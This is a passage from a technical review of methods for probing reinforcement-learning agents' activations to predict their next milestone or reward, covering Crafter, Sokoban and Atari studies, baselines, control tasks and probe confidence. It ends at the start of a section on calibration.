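**The expected reward at each step.** In *temporal reward decomposition*, which Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, an agent outputs a list of expected rewards instead of a single value. The list has one entry for each of the next $N$ steps and a last entry for everything after them, and its sum equals the ordinary value estimate. In their example, a drone can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each or up to reach a chest worth 4 points. With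 a discount factor of 0.95, the values are 3.52 and 3.26, which look similar. The lists are quite different:

- down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81
- up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26

If every reward is either 0 or 1, the expected reward at a step, with the discount divided out, equals the probability of receiving a reward of 1 at that step. This is almost true in Crafter, but the target would have to leave out the small rewards for health. Even then, the expected rewards would give the probability of reaching *some* milestone at each step but wouldn't show which one.

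Towers and colleagues got these lists by retraining Atari agents with a larger output layer and a new loss, not by reading them from a finished agent's activations. Retraining did little harm to performance (in Breakout, one retrained agent scored 399.0 against the original's 386.9). When they trained only the sum of the list, as ordinary value learning does, the entries didn't converge to the correct rewards. So an agent can have accurate values without accurate predictions of the individual rewards, and a list learned in retraining isn't evidence that the original agent had one.

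**One predictor for each source of reward.** Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a separate network for each source $c$, such as a goal or a staircase that the agent should avoid. The training target is

$$U_c(s_t,a_t) = |r^c_{t+1}| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

This would distinguish between milestones, but the maximum over actions makes it unsuitable for predicting behaviour, because it measures how quickly an agent *could* reach the source. The prediction for drinking would be high beside a lake even if the agent always walked past. Replacing the maximum with the value for the agent's own next action would fix that. These networks also learn from the agent's experience, not its activations, so their success isn't evidence of what the agent represents.

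For Crafter, the joint target of milestone and waiting time is the most informative, and researchers can still derive the 22-way label from it to compare with earlier results.

### Predicting four agents in Sokoban

Chung and colleagues tested how much an agent's internal computation helps in predicting what it will do. They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can get a box permanently stuck. They trained four kinds of agent for 25 million steps each, with three random seeds per kind:

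- MuZero, which searches through futures simulated by a learned world model. The predictor received the simulated future that the search had visited most.
- Thinker, which learns for itself how to use a world model. The predictor received all its simulated futures.
- DRC, a recurrent network that processes each image several times before it acts. It has no world model, but earlier work found planning-like behaviour in it. The predictor received its hidden states.
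- IMPALA, an actor-critic agent, here without memory. The predictor received the output of its last convolutional layer.

Each agent then played by always taking its most probable action. This gave 50,000 states for training the predictor, 10,000 for deciding when to stop training and 10,000 for testing. The predictor was a convolutional network followed by a three-layer transformer, so it was far more powerful than a linear probe. It also always received the current state and action, which were the only inputs to a baseline predictor.

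The first task was to predict the next five actions, with no credit unless all five were right. For MuZero, access to the simulated future raised accuracy from 40% to 87%, and Thinker showed a similar gain. The hidden states of DRC and the activations of IMPALA helped moderately. (In their slides, Chung and colleagues call the gain for IMPALA minimal.)

The IMPALA agent had no memory, so it computed its activations from the same image that the baseline predictor received. IMPALA's gain over the baseline must therefore have come from the activations making the relevant information easier to extract, not from extra information. Chung and colleagues leave open whether the activations contained something like a plan or just a more convenient description of the board.

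The second task was to predict an event, namely whether the agent would stand on a blue square within five steps. Chung and colleagues painted one random empty square blue in each level, and the colour had no effect on the game. For DRC and IMPALA, internal activations didn't improve this prediction at all, probably because training gave the networks no reason to represent the blue square. The predictor did slightly better when it received the output of all three of IMPALA's convolutional blocks instead of only the last, which suggests that the earlier layers still contained the square's position.

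MuZero and Thinker did much better on the blue square, but their world models had an additional loss for reconstructing the whole image. Chung and colleagues added it so that the models would represent features unrelated to reward. Part of the advantage may therefore come from this loss rather than from planning itself.

They also tried a method that needs no activations, running DRC and IMPALA for five steps in a learned world model and giving the predictor the result. When the world model was accurate, this led to better predictions than even the planners' internal simulations did. With deliberately poor world models, predictions of actions generally worsened more than they did for the planners, and the results for events were mixed.

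Crafter's milestones do affect reward, so the blue square isn't evidence that a milestone probe should fail. It is more relevant to milestones that an agent almost never reaches, such as iron, because training gives the agent about as little reason to represent them as to represent a blue square.

### Where to read the activations

A network without memory computes each layer from the one before, so later layers can lose information about the image but can't add any. They may, however, arrange what is left so that a linear probe finds it more easily. Probe accuracy can therefore rise from one layer to the next even when the later layer contains less information.

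In the Crafter network, the convolutional layers output 8,192 numbers. The first dense layer reduces these to 256, and the second expands them to the 1,024 that make up the latent representation, which can't contain any information missing from the 256. Moon and colleagues probed this representation but report no probes of the earlier layers, so we can't tell whether the encoder lost information about the next milestone or kept it in a form that a linear probe can't use.

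Their policy and value heads share one encoder. A probe of a shared encoder can find information that only one head uses, and its accuracy doesn't reveal which. Other agents have separate networks for the actor and the critic, and then the choice of network matters a great deal. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured the difference through *mutual information*, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For PPO agents on Procgen, the collection of games that includes Heist, separating the networks changed the information in each representation as follows:

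| Information about | Actor, compared with shared | Critic, compared with shared |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The last row matters most for a next-milestone probe. The critic's representation contained far more information about how states follow one another, so it seems the more promising place to look for information about the future. However, Garcin and colleagues didn't probe for milestones.

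They also explain why an actor may not need such information. Imagine an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The smallest representation that allows perfect decisions has two values, "accept" and "reject", and the current value gives no information about the next part. A critic for the same agent needs more information, such as how many parts are left. Real networks don't compress this far, but the example shows that an agent can act perfectly with a representation that doesn't predict anything. This counts against inferring poor action sequences from weak prediction, as Moon and colleagues do.

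The same difference may also appear in Pong. In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues studied PPO agents with separate policy and critic networks. They found the value of a state in the critic's late layers using a method without labels, but in the policy network they could find it only by training a probe on the critic's outputs. In some layers, they found which side the ball was on instead when they used the method without labels. They describe the work as an initial exploration and report no accuracy figures, so this is weak evidence.

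### Whose episodes to use

Moon and colleagues' labels came from an expert's episodes. If $\phi$ is the PPO agent's encoder, their probe estimated

$$P_{\text{expert}}(y \mid \phi(s)) \quad\text{and not}\quad P_{\text{PPO}}(y \mid \phi(s))$$

The expert's next milestone can differ a lot from the PPO agent's. Suppose that, with coal on one side and a cow on the other, the expert usually goes for the coal and the PPO agent for the cow. Even if the PPO agent's activations perfectly encoded its own next milestone, a probe trained on them with the expert's labels would have to learn that "cow" in the activations means "coal" in the labels. That mapping may work in some situations but not in others, and the probe would then do badly even though the activations predict the agent's own future.

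Expert episodes contain more of the rare milestones, and they let researchers test several encoders on the same states and labels, so that no encoder gets an easier test. They are a reasonable choice for measuring how much an encoder captures about a scene and about what a good player would do in it, but not for asking what the agent itself will do.

The comparison with achievement distillation has another problem, because the expert was itself trained with that method and so probably behaved more like the distilled agent than like the plain PPO agent. If so, the labels were closer to the distilled agent's own future than to the PPO agent's. This could account for part of the gap between the two encoders (44.9% and 73.6%), though nobody has measured how much.

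A fairer design would test both encoders on episodes from both agents, and ideally from a third agent trained by an unrelated method. If each encoder did better than the other on its own agent's episodes, the choice of expert would matter. Accuracies on different sets of episodes are not directly comparable, because one agent may be more predictable than another.

A researcher can also combine the expert's wide coverage with labels from the agent's own future. To do this, they save the full game state at some point in an expert's episode, hand control to the PPO agent being probed, and use the new milestone it reaches as the label.

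Ruggeri and colleagues point out that learning event probabilities directly from labels requires episodes in which the agent chose every later action itself. Their method also avoids the need for complete episodes. It learns the prediction for $h$ steps ahead from a single recorded step and the prediction for $h-1$ steps ahead, using the action the agent would take in the new state. Another player can supply the recorded steps, provided they cover enough different actions.

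On the taxi problem, the method's estimates could be compared with exact probabilities. For the agent's chosen actions, the mean squared error was below 0.0005 for every event, but the largest single errors were between 0.12 and 0.28. For other actions, single errors reached 0.78. The method is therefore accurate on average but can be badly wrong in individual states, and Crafter has far more states than the taxi problem.

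How the agent picks its actions also matters. Chung and colleagues' greedy agents always took the same action in the same situation, whereas a PPO agent normally draws its actions at random from its policy. Greedy play is easier to predict, but it isn't how the PPO agent behaved during training.

### Keeping episodes apart

Two states a few steps apart usually look almost the same and have the same next milestone. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe can label the test state correctly by recognising the place. It might learn that a particular lake beside two trees goes with "collect coal", which is useless in any other episode.

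*Supplementary Material for Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* doesn't mention keeping episodes apart. If Moon and colleagues drew their 50,000 training states at random from all 215,578, each state had about a 23% chance of being in the training set. For a typical test state, the chance that at least one of the ten states within five steps of it was in the training set would be

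$$1 - (1 - 0.232)^{10} \approx 0.93$$

Nearly every test state would have closely resembled a state in the training data. Moon and colleagues have published their code, so anyone comparing a new result with theirs should first check whether the code shows how they split the data.

If there was leakage, both encoders' accuracies are probably too high, but it's hard to say which gained more. Leakage raises a probe's accuracy more when the encoder retains details of the particular map. Achievement distillation discourages such details, so leakage may have helped the plain PPO encoder more and made the reported gap too small. The choice of expert probably had the opposite effect.

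The remedy is to assign whole episodes to the training set or the test set before drawing any states. In Crafter, this also separates the worlds, but in games that reuse levels, the researcher has to separate the levels too, as Chung and colleagues did. Training the same probe on a random split of states as well would show how much leakage matters, since any extra accuracy on that split would come mostly from recognising episodes.

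States within an episode are still correlated when the data are split by episode. If episodes averaged 400 steps and contained a dozen milestones each, the 215,578 states would include only about 6,500 separate waits for a milestone. Error bars should therefore come from resampling whole episodes, not single states.

### A recipe for the dataset

1. Freeze the agent and record complete episodes of its own play, with actions drawn as they were in training.
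2. Assign whole episodes to training, validation and test sets before sampling any states. Keep every continuation of a saved game in the same set as the original.
3. For each state, store the next new milestone and the number of steps until it. Use a separate class for states with no further milestone, and drop states whose future the recording cuts off.
4. Limit the number of states from any one wait, so that slow milestones don't dominate.
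5. Save the activations of several layers, and of both networks if the actor and critic are separate. Save the raw observations as well.
6. If rare milestones are missing, start the agent from saved points in an expert's episodes and label the states with what the agent does next.
7. To compare two training methods, run every encoder on the same episodes, and include episodes from an agent trained by neither method.

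## What a probe's accuracy shows, and against which baseline

The uniform guess of 4.5% is the wrong standard for the Crafter probe's 44.9%, because some milestones label far more states than others. Anyone who knows only the share $p_i$ of each label can beat 4.5%:

- Guessing each milestone in proportion to its share is right with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$.
- Always guessing the most common milestone is right with probability $\max_i p_i$.

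Suppose one milestone is the correct label for 30% of the states, two others for 15% each, and the remaining 19 share the last 40% equally. Guessing each milestone in proportion to its frequency is right 14.3% of the time, and always guessing the most common one is right 30% of the time. An accuracy of 44.9% would be about ten times that of guessing uniformly among the 22 milestones, but only 1.5 times that of always guessing the most common one.

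Moon and colleagues don't report how often each milestone occurs, so the accuracy of always predicting the most common one is unknown. It is probably below 44.9%, because a linear probe can match it by ignoring the activations and using only its offsets.

The missing baseline doesn't affect the gap between the plain and distilled encoders, since both probes had the same test states and labels. It does matter for claims about how much information a single encoder contains.

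### Time and inventory

A stronger baseline predicts from simple facts about the state, without access to the network. In Crafter, the obvious facts are the step number and the inventory. Agents tend to collect wood early and iron late, and an agent with a new wood pickaxe and no stone will often collect stone next. The inventory is only 16 numbers: health, food, drink, energy, six materials and six tools. The Crafter study has no baseline of this kind. If a small classifier trained on those 16 numbers reached 44.9%, the Crafter result would show little more than that the encoder had kept the inventory, which every image displays.

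An experiment on language-model agents shows how much this can matter. In *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) probed the hidden state just before each action to predict whether the agent needed to condense its history (compression) or retrieve something that had dropped out of it (recall). They used a language model to label 72,912 decision points and kept all states from the same question in the same data split. The score is AUROC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher probe output than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

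| Input to the predictor | Compression | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Context length and turn count | 0.751 | 0.552 |
| Metadata | 0.758 | 0.549 |
| Hidden state, linear probe | 0.831 | 0.765 |
| Hidden state, one hidden layer | 0.827 | 0.763 |

A probe on the hidden state predicts both compression and recall well. Length and turn count alone provide about three quarters of its improvement over guessing for compression, but only a fifth for recall. The recall result is therefore much more informative about the model, which would be easy to miss without this baseline.

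Researchers can also build such a baseline into the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a language model's chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often from early positions in the chain than from late ones, so a probe could score well by inferring the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still learn how success depends on position, but nothing else. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

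*Refit the Probe* (2026) instead swaps complete label sequences between examples, which also preserves any relationship between position and label. On a task about nested brackets, predicting from position alone gives 24.2% accuracy. The control probes stayed within 0.1 points of that, while the real probes reached 100%.

For Crafter, the equivalent control would shuffle next-milestone labels among states with the same inventory and a similar step number. The difference in accuracy between the real probe and the control would then measure how much information the probe extracts beyond inventory and step number.

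### Random labels

Shuffling all the labels across all the states removes any relationship for a probe to learn, so the probe should do no better on new episodes than always guessing the most common label. A higher score indicates a mistake in the setup. This test doesn't measure how much of a good score on the real labels is due to the probe's own learning.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to test how well a probe can memorise labels. They probed ELMo, a language model, for parts of speech. In their *control task*, they assigned each distinct word a random part of speech and used the same one in every sentence. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise each word's label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

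| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raises the probe's accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. The larger probe's high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's, though the linear probe also memorises a lot.

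Control accuracy also depends on the representation, which makes it harder to interpret. With the same linear probe, it falls from 71.2% on ELMo's first contextual layer to 65.2% on its second, presumably because words are harder to tell apart in the second layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy comes only from the probe. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, although other experiments in the paper had suggested the opposite.

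*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that needs no control task. It counts the bits needed to transmit the labels together with the probe that predicts them, so a probe that has to memorise its answers requires more bits even if its accuracy is the same.

A control task assigns random labels to something that recurs in the training and test data, as words do. Crafter's worlds don't recur, but sets of tools do, so a researcher could assign each set a random milestone. To measure leakage, the researcher could instead give all the states in each wait between two milestones the same random label, then randomly split the individual states between the training and test data. A probe could predict these labels only by identifying which wait a state came from. The difference between its accuracy and that of always guessing the most common label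 would therefore show how much a random split inflates results.

### An untrained encoder

A network with random weights still turns different images into different vectors, and a probe can often extract a good deal of information from them. Probing an untrained copy of the encoder therefore shows how much of the accuracy comes from the input and the architecture rather than from training.

That share can be large. Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained version of ELMo's contextual layers, and a linear probe got 96.3% of the parts of speech right, compared with 96.6% for the trained second layer. Judged by accuracy alone, training made almost no difference. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained version and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that the probe of the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

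Wijmans and colleagues compared their navigation agents with untrained networks, but Moon and colleagues report no such comparison for Crafter. Adding one would take little work. The untrained network should have the same layer sizes and input scaling as the trained encoder, and the researcher should average the probe's accuracy over several random initialisations.

### The raw observation

Since a memoryless encoder can't add information to its input, the mutual information between the latent representation $z$ and the next milestone $Y$ can't exceed that between the current image $o$ and $Y$:

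$$I(z;Y) \le I(o;Y)$$

This is the *data processing inequality*. It means that no probe of a memoryless encoder, however accurate, can show that the agent has information about its future that its input lacks. Training can only make information already in the input easier to extract.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that captures this. They give the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computation, the encrypted text is as informative as the plain text. For any realistic reader, it is nearly useless until somebody decrypts it. Their measure therefore specifies which predictors the reader may use. If $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of allowed predictors and $f[x](y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to $y$ after receiving $x$, the remaining uncertainty is

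$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

This is the lowest cross-entropy that any allowed predictor can achieve. The *usable information* is the reduction from the uncertainty without any input:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Processing can greatly increase this measure when $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear probes, but not when $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, because the measure then equals mutual information. For linear probes, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the entropy of the label shares, so the measure already includes the frequency baseline. That entropy would be 4.46 bits for 22 equally common milestones and is 3.57 bits for the invented shares above.

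Suppose an agent has a lake on one side and a cow on the other, and always continues in the direction it is facing. Let $f$ be +1 if it faces east and −1 if it faces west, and let $l$ be +1 if the lake is to the east and −1 if it is to the west. All four combinations are equally likely. The agent drinks next if $f = l$ and otherwise eats the cow, so $f$ and $l$ together determine the next milestone. But a linear probe of $f$ and $l$ can't do better than predicting 50–50, because neither number helps on its own and a linear probe can't multiply them. The usable information is therefore 0 bits. An encoder that outputs the product $fl$ raises it to 1 bit without adding any information to its input.

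A decomposition that *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) credits to Zhu and Rudzicz leads to the same conclusion. It splits a probe's cross-entropy into three parts:

$$\text{cross-entropy} = H(Y) - I(z;Y) + \text{probe error}$$

The last term, the probe error, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones given $z$. The entropy $H(Y)$ is the same for a probe of the image as for a probe of $z$, and $I(z;Y)$ can't exceed $I(o;Y)$. So if the probe of $z$ has the lower cross-entropy, it must have the lower probe error.

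Two raw-observation baselines are worth running. Comparing a linear probe of $z$ with a linear probe of the image shows whether the encoder has made the next milestone easier to extract. A convolutional network trained on the image estimates how much information about the milestone could be extracted from it. If the linear probe of $z$ came close to the convolutional network's accuracy, the encoder would have lost little of that information and made most of it linearly decodable.

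Linear probes are a sensible choice for $z$ because the policy and value heads are also linear, so the heads could in principle directly use whatever a linear probe finds there. This reasoning doesn't apply to the image, which the heads never receive.

Comparing a representation's accuracy with the baseline's can also hide what the representation adds. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out that a representation containing only information the baseline lacks would add to the baseline even if it scored worse. They propose training one probe on the baseline and the representation together, training another on the baseline with zeros in place of the representation, and subtracting the second result from the first. In ELMo, an ordinary comparison with the input layer gave the first contextual layer 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information and the second 0.16.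 With their method, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent loss between the layers was information that the input layer already provided. In Crafter, the combined probe would receive the image and $z$ side by side.

### Agents with memory

A recurrent network or a transformer with a buffer of past observations can have information that the current image lacks, such as whether the agent has already killed a zombie. So if a probe of the network is more accurate than a probe of the current image, that is evidence of memory, which the agent could have without computing anything about its future.

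By the data processing inequality, an agent's activations can't carry more information about the next reward than the whole history of observations and actions. The fair baseline is therefore a probe that receives this history, or at least a summary such as the list of milestones reached so far. If a probe on the activations predicts reward better than a probe on the current image, but no better than one on the image plus that list, the simplest explanation is that the agent keeps track of what it has done.

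### The Craftax study

A 2025 study included the comparison with raw observations that the Crafter study lacks. It used Craftax, an extended version of Crafter with more creatures, items and milestones. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters and a buffer of past observations, trained with PPO for 1 billion steps. Its input was symbolic, meaning a numerical description of the visible world instead of an image.

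The study's author wanted to find out whether the agent represented a current goal, and whether changing that representation would change what the agent pursued. Linear probes of the activations predicted four things:

- the next milestone the agent would be rewarded for
- the next type of item it would gather
- the next item it would craft
- the next visible square it would interact with

All four probes were highly accurate, and linear probes of the raw observation did just as well. The observation and inventory often make it clear what a competent player should do next. The author also tried *steering*, which means adding a probe's weight vector to the activations to try to push the agent towards the corresponding goal, but this didn't change the agent's goals.

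The probe results alone don't justify the conclusion that the agent doesn't explicitly represent goals. If the next milestone is already easy to extract from the observation, it will probably be easy to extract from the activations too, whether or not the agent uses it as a goal. We would therefore expect the observation probe and the activation probe to perform equally well in either case. When both probes are accurate, there is also little room for a difference between them. A more sensitive test would compare them only in states where the observation probe is wrong or unsure.

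The tie is still informative because this agent had a memory, so its activations could have contained useful facts about the past that were missing from its current observation. Linear probes found no benefit from any such facts. The failed steering is separate but weak evidence against a goal representation, since steering can also fail when it is applied at the wrong layer or strength.

The author had more success with the weights. The method had three steps:

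1. Train a copy of the agent for another 50 million steps with a changed reward, for example only for killing cows. A penalty on the absolute size of each weight's change kept the copy close to the original.
2. Find the weights that changed most and transplant only those into the original agent.
3. Play 1,000 episodes under the changed reward.

The twelve rewards were for hunting four kinds of creature, making torches or arrows, gathering four materials, and placing stone on water or lava. Replacing between 500 and 50,000 of the original agent's 5 million weights with those of the retrained copy was enough for it to do as well as the copy.

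The sets of weights were not arbitrary. The sets for zombies and skeletons overlapped a good deal, as expected for two tasks that require combat. Five retraining runs with the same reward changed many of the same weights, whereas random sets of that size would have almost none in common. Transplanting the sets for two rewards at once, and averaging any weights that appeared in both, made the agent mostly pursue both goals.

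This shows that small changes can redirect the agent. It doesn't show that the original agent already had "goal weights", because the retraining may have created the new behaviour. The number of changed weights is small partly because the method penalises absolute changes, which tends to leave most weights almost untouched. The author suggests that the retraining may have strengthened reflexes that certain situations trigger, such as mining coal when coal is near, and sees no sign in the results of long-term reasoning about goals.

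### Would pixels have been a weaker baseline?

The Craftax baseline had an advantage that a probe of Crafter images would lack, because symbolic observations store the contents of each square and the number of pickaxes as separate numbers. A linear probe can therefore give "iron two squares to the left" its own weight, which it couldn't do with an image because no single pixel represents iron.

However, the difference may be smaller than it seems. Crafter draws its world on a fixed grid of squares, each about 7 × 7 pixels. With three colour channels, that makes 147 numbers per square, and the game has only a few dozen textures. As long as no texture is a weighted sum of the others, some weighted sum of those 147 numbers equals 1 for iron and 0 for everything else. So a linear probe of the pixels could in principle recover most of what the symbols provide during the day. This is harder at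 night, when the game darkens the picture and adds noise.

Those weights would be hard to learn in practice. A linear probe of the 64 × 64 image needs about 270,000 weights for 22 milestones, twelve times as many as a probe of the 1,024-number latent vector. Many of the 50,000 training states are near-duplicates, so the pixel probe would overfit more. Symbols are therefore probably a stronger baseline than pixels. A researcher who found that Crafter activations beat raw pixels should repeat the comparison with a symbolic description of the same view before concluding that the encoder does more than recognise objects.

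### Linear and nonlinear probes

A network can hold information in a form that a linear probe can't extract. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites nonlinear probes that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages. A more powerful probe finds more information, but its success is weaker evidence that the network, rather than the probe, did the computation.

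Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, compared both kinds on two world models for Atari games. IRIS divides each frame into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next frame by removing noise from an image step by step. Zhang probed each model's layers on 10,000 frames per game, with the true positions taken from the game's memory. The score is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. These are the best layers for Breakout:

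| Probe input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

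The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are not evidence of what the models learned, because the results in the raw-pixel row are equally good. The ball's position, however, was much easier to extract from both models than from the pixels. The ball is small and can be almost anywhere, so no simple weighted sum of pixels gives its position.

The size of that improvement is uncertain, though. A negative $R^2$ means the probe does worse on new data than always predicting the average would. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that $R^2$ has no lower limit when a probe extrapolates badly, and reports anything below −1 as −1. The −1.31 for raw pixels therefore reflects a probe that overfitted or extrapolated badly, and a more strongly regularised one might have come closer to 0. The untrained model's −1.14 for the paddle is also odd, since the paddle is so easy to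 extract from the pixels. Zhang doesn't say whether the test frames came from separate episodes, as they did in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*.

In the best layers, the nonlinear probes gained at most 0.10. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, however, the linear probe scored −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position and the nonlinear one scored 0.91. Someone who had only used linear probes there would have thought that the model had lost the ball. (Zhang calls the difference between the two probes a "selectivity gap", which is unrelated to selectivity in Hewitt and Liang's sense.)

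Zhang also shifted IRIS's activations along the probes' directions and found that larger shifts changed the model's predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses these representations, but a large enough shift in almost any direction would disrupt the predictions. Shifts in random directions would have been a useful control. Zhang also measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way.

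One practical way to choose a probe's size is to compare how much widening it helps with true labels and with shuffled ones. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of how well robot-control models encode their progress through a task, does this by varying the width of the probe's hidden layers. If widening helps much more with the true labels, the representation probably contains information that a linear probe misses. For a next-milestone probe, the comparison should also include a probe trained on raw observations at each width. The encoder's advantage over raw observations ought to shrink as the probes grow, because a sufficiently powerful probe can compute the encoder's features itself.

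### Does a better probe mean a better agent?

In *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) used nine Atari games to test whether probe accuracy predicts how well an agent can learn to play. They trained encoders on recorded play without using any rewards, froze them, and trained a linear probe to detect whether a reward occurred in the current state. They then trained agents on the same frozen encoders. A probe took 10 minutes per run and an agent 8 to 12 hours, so researchers could save a lot of computation if probe accuracy predicted agent performance.

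Encoders on which the reward probe scored higher generally led to better game scores. Across the nine setups listed, the probe's F1 score ranged from 52.7 to 70.3, and the agents' average game score from 0.24 to 0.96, where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. The rank correlation between the two works out at 0.93, although an encoder with an F1 of 67.7 led to a game score of 0.83, while one with 69.0 led to only 0.58. A probe for an expert's next action predicted game scores less well, with correlations of 0.57 or 0.39 depending on how the games were averaged. *On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2023) later adopted both probes.

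This result may not carry over to next-milestone probes, for two reasons. Zhang and colleagues' probe detects a reward in the present state, which may be visible on the screen, whereas a next-milestone probe predicts a milestone that may be a hundred steps away. Their agents also used a frozen encoder, so a poor encoder directly limited how well they could play. In Crafter, the encoder and the policy learn together, and better play can improve the encoder.

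Another limit, identified by Zhang and colleagues, is that all encoders score about the same when a target is so easy that even an untrained network makes it linearly separable. The small differences between their scores are then noise.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) illustrates that limit. It introduced a world model that plans by simulating sequences of actions and choosing the one that ends closest to the goal. In TwoRoom, where a dot has to move between two rooms through a door, a linear probe's estimates of the dot's position had a correlation of 0.996 with its true position. Yet the model reached only about 87% of its goals, compared with 97–100% for the other methods, one of which had probe results that were no better.

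Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, rebuilt the model independently. The position probe was nearly perfect in every configuration Singh trained, including those whose predictor never learned to simulate movement properly. Yet with distant goals and a budget of 150 steps, three versions of the model reached between 14% and 80% of their goals. The position probe clearly couldn't have predicted this spread, because the encoder had located the dot and the differences in planning came from elsewhere. All of Singh's figures come from single training runs, so the exact spread may not be typical.

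Differences in probe results between papers may come from the frames or procedure used to test the probes. In Singh's logs, probes fitted during training gave $R^2$ values of 0.992 to 0.997 for one version of the encoder and 0.931 to 0.953 for another. When Singh tested both versions on the same 4,000 frames with the same procedure, the difference shrank to 0.0006.

Probe scores have had some value in predicting how well language models perform after further training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* describes a 2022 experiment that tested this on six classification tasks, using probes for linguistic properties. For each task, three selected probe scores predicted performance with less error than random features did. The three were the best of many candidates, so the error looks smaller than it would be on new models.

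These findings are compatible. A probe can rank encoders when its target is hard enough to separate them and the encoder is what limits performance. A next-milestone probe in Crafter meets the first condition, with accuracies of 44.9% and 73.6% for two encoders, but two encoders are too few to tell whether it meets the second. A proper test would need a dozen or more agents that differ in network size, training time and method, and would check whether the probe predicts their Crafter scores better than the inventory baseline does on the same agents' episodes.

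## Measuring a probe's confidence and calibration

Moon and colleagues concluded from the median of 0.240 that the PPO probe lacked confidence. Whether that follows depends on what "confidence" means, because researchers use the word for at least three different quantities.

### Three quantities called confidence

Suppose a probe gives the 22 milestones probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_{22}$, and milestone $y$ turns out to be next.

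- The *true-label probability* is $p_y$. Moon and colleagues call this confidence.
- The *top probability* is $\max_j p_j$, the probability of the probe's first choice. Work on calibration usually calls this confidence.
- The *entropy* is $H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$. It is 0 bits if one milestone has all the probability and 4.46 bits if all 22 have the same.

Here are three invented predictions:

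| Predicted probabilities | Next milestone | True-label probability | Top probability | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cow 0.80, drink 0.10, wood 0.10 | cow | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| cow 0.80, drink 0.10, wood 0.10 | drink | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| cow 0.45, drink 0.35, wood 0.20 | drink | 0.35 | 0.45 | 1.51 |

In the second row, the probe is confident and wrong. Its true-label probability is the lowest in the table, although the probe is much more confident there than in the third row. A low true-label probability can therefore come from hesitation or from a confident mistake. Unlike the top probability and the entropy, which depend only on the prediction, the true-label probability also depends on the outcome, so it can't be calculated until the next milestone is known.

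Entropy also depends on how the probe divides the remaining probability. Two predictions can both have a top probability of 0.4 but different entropies. If the other 0.6 is split between two milestones, as 0.4 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.52 bits, about the same as for three equally likely milestones. If the 0.6 is spread evenly over the other 21 milestones, the entropy is 3.61 bits, about the same as for twelve equally likely milestones.

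None of the three measures calibration. For that, we have to compare the probabilities with how often the predictions come true.

### Calibration and its usual measure

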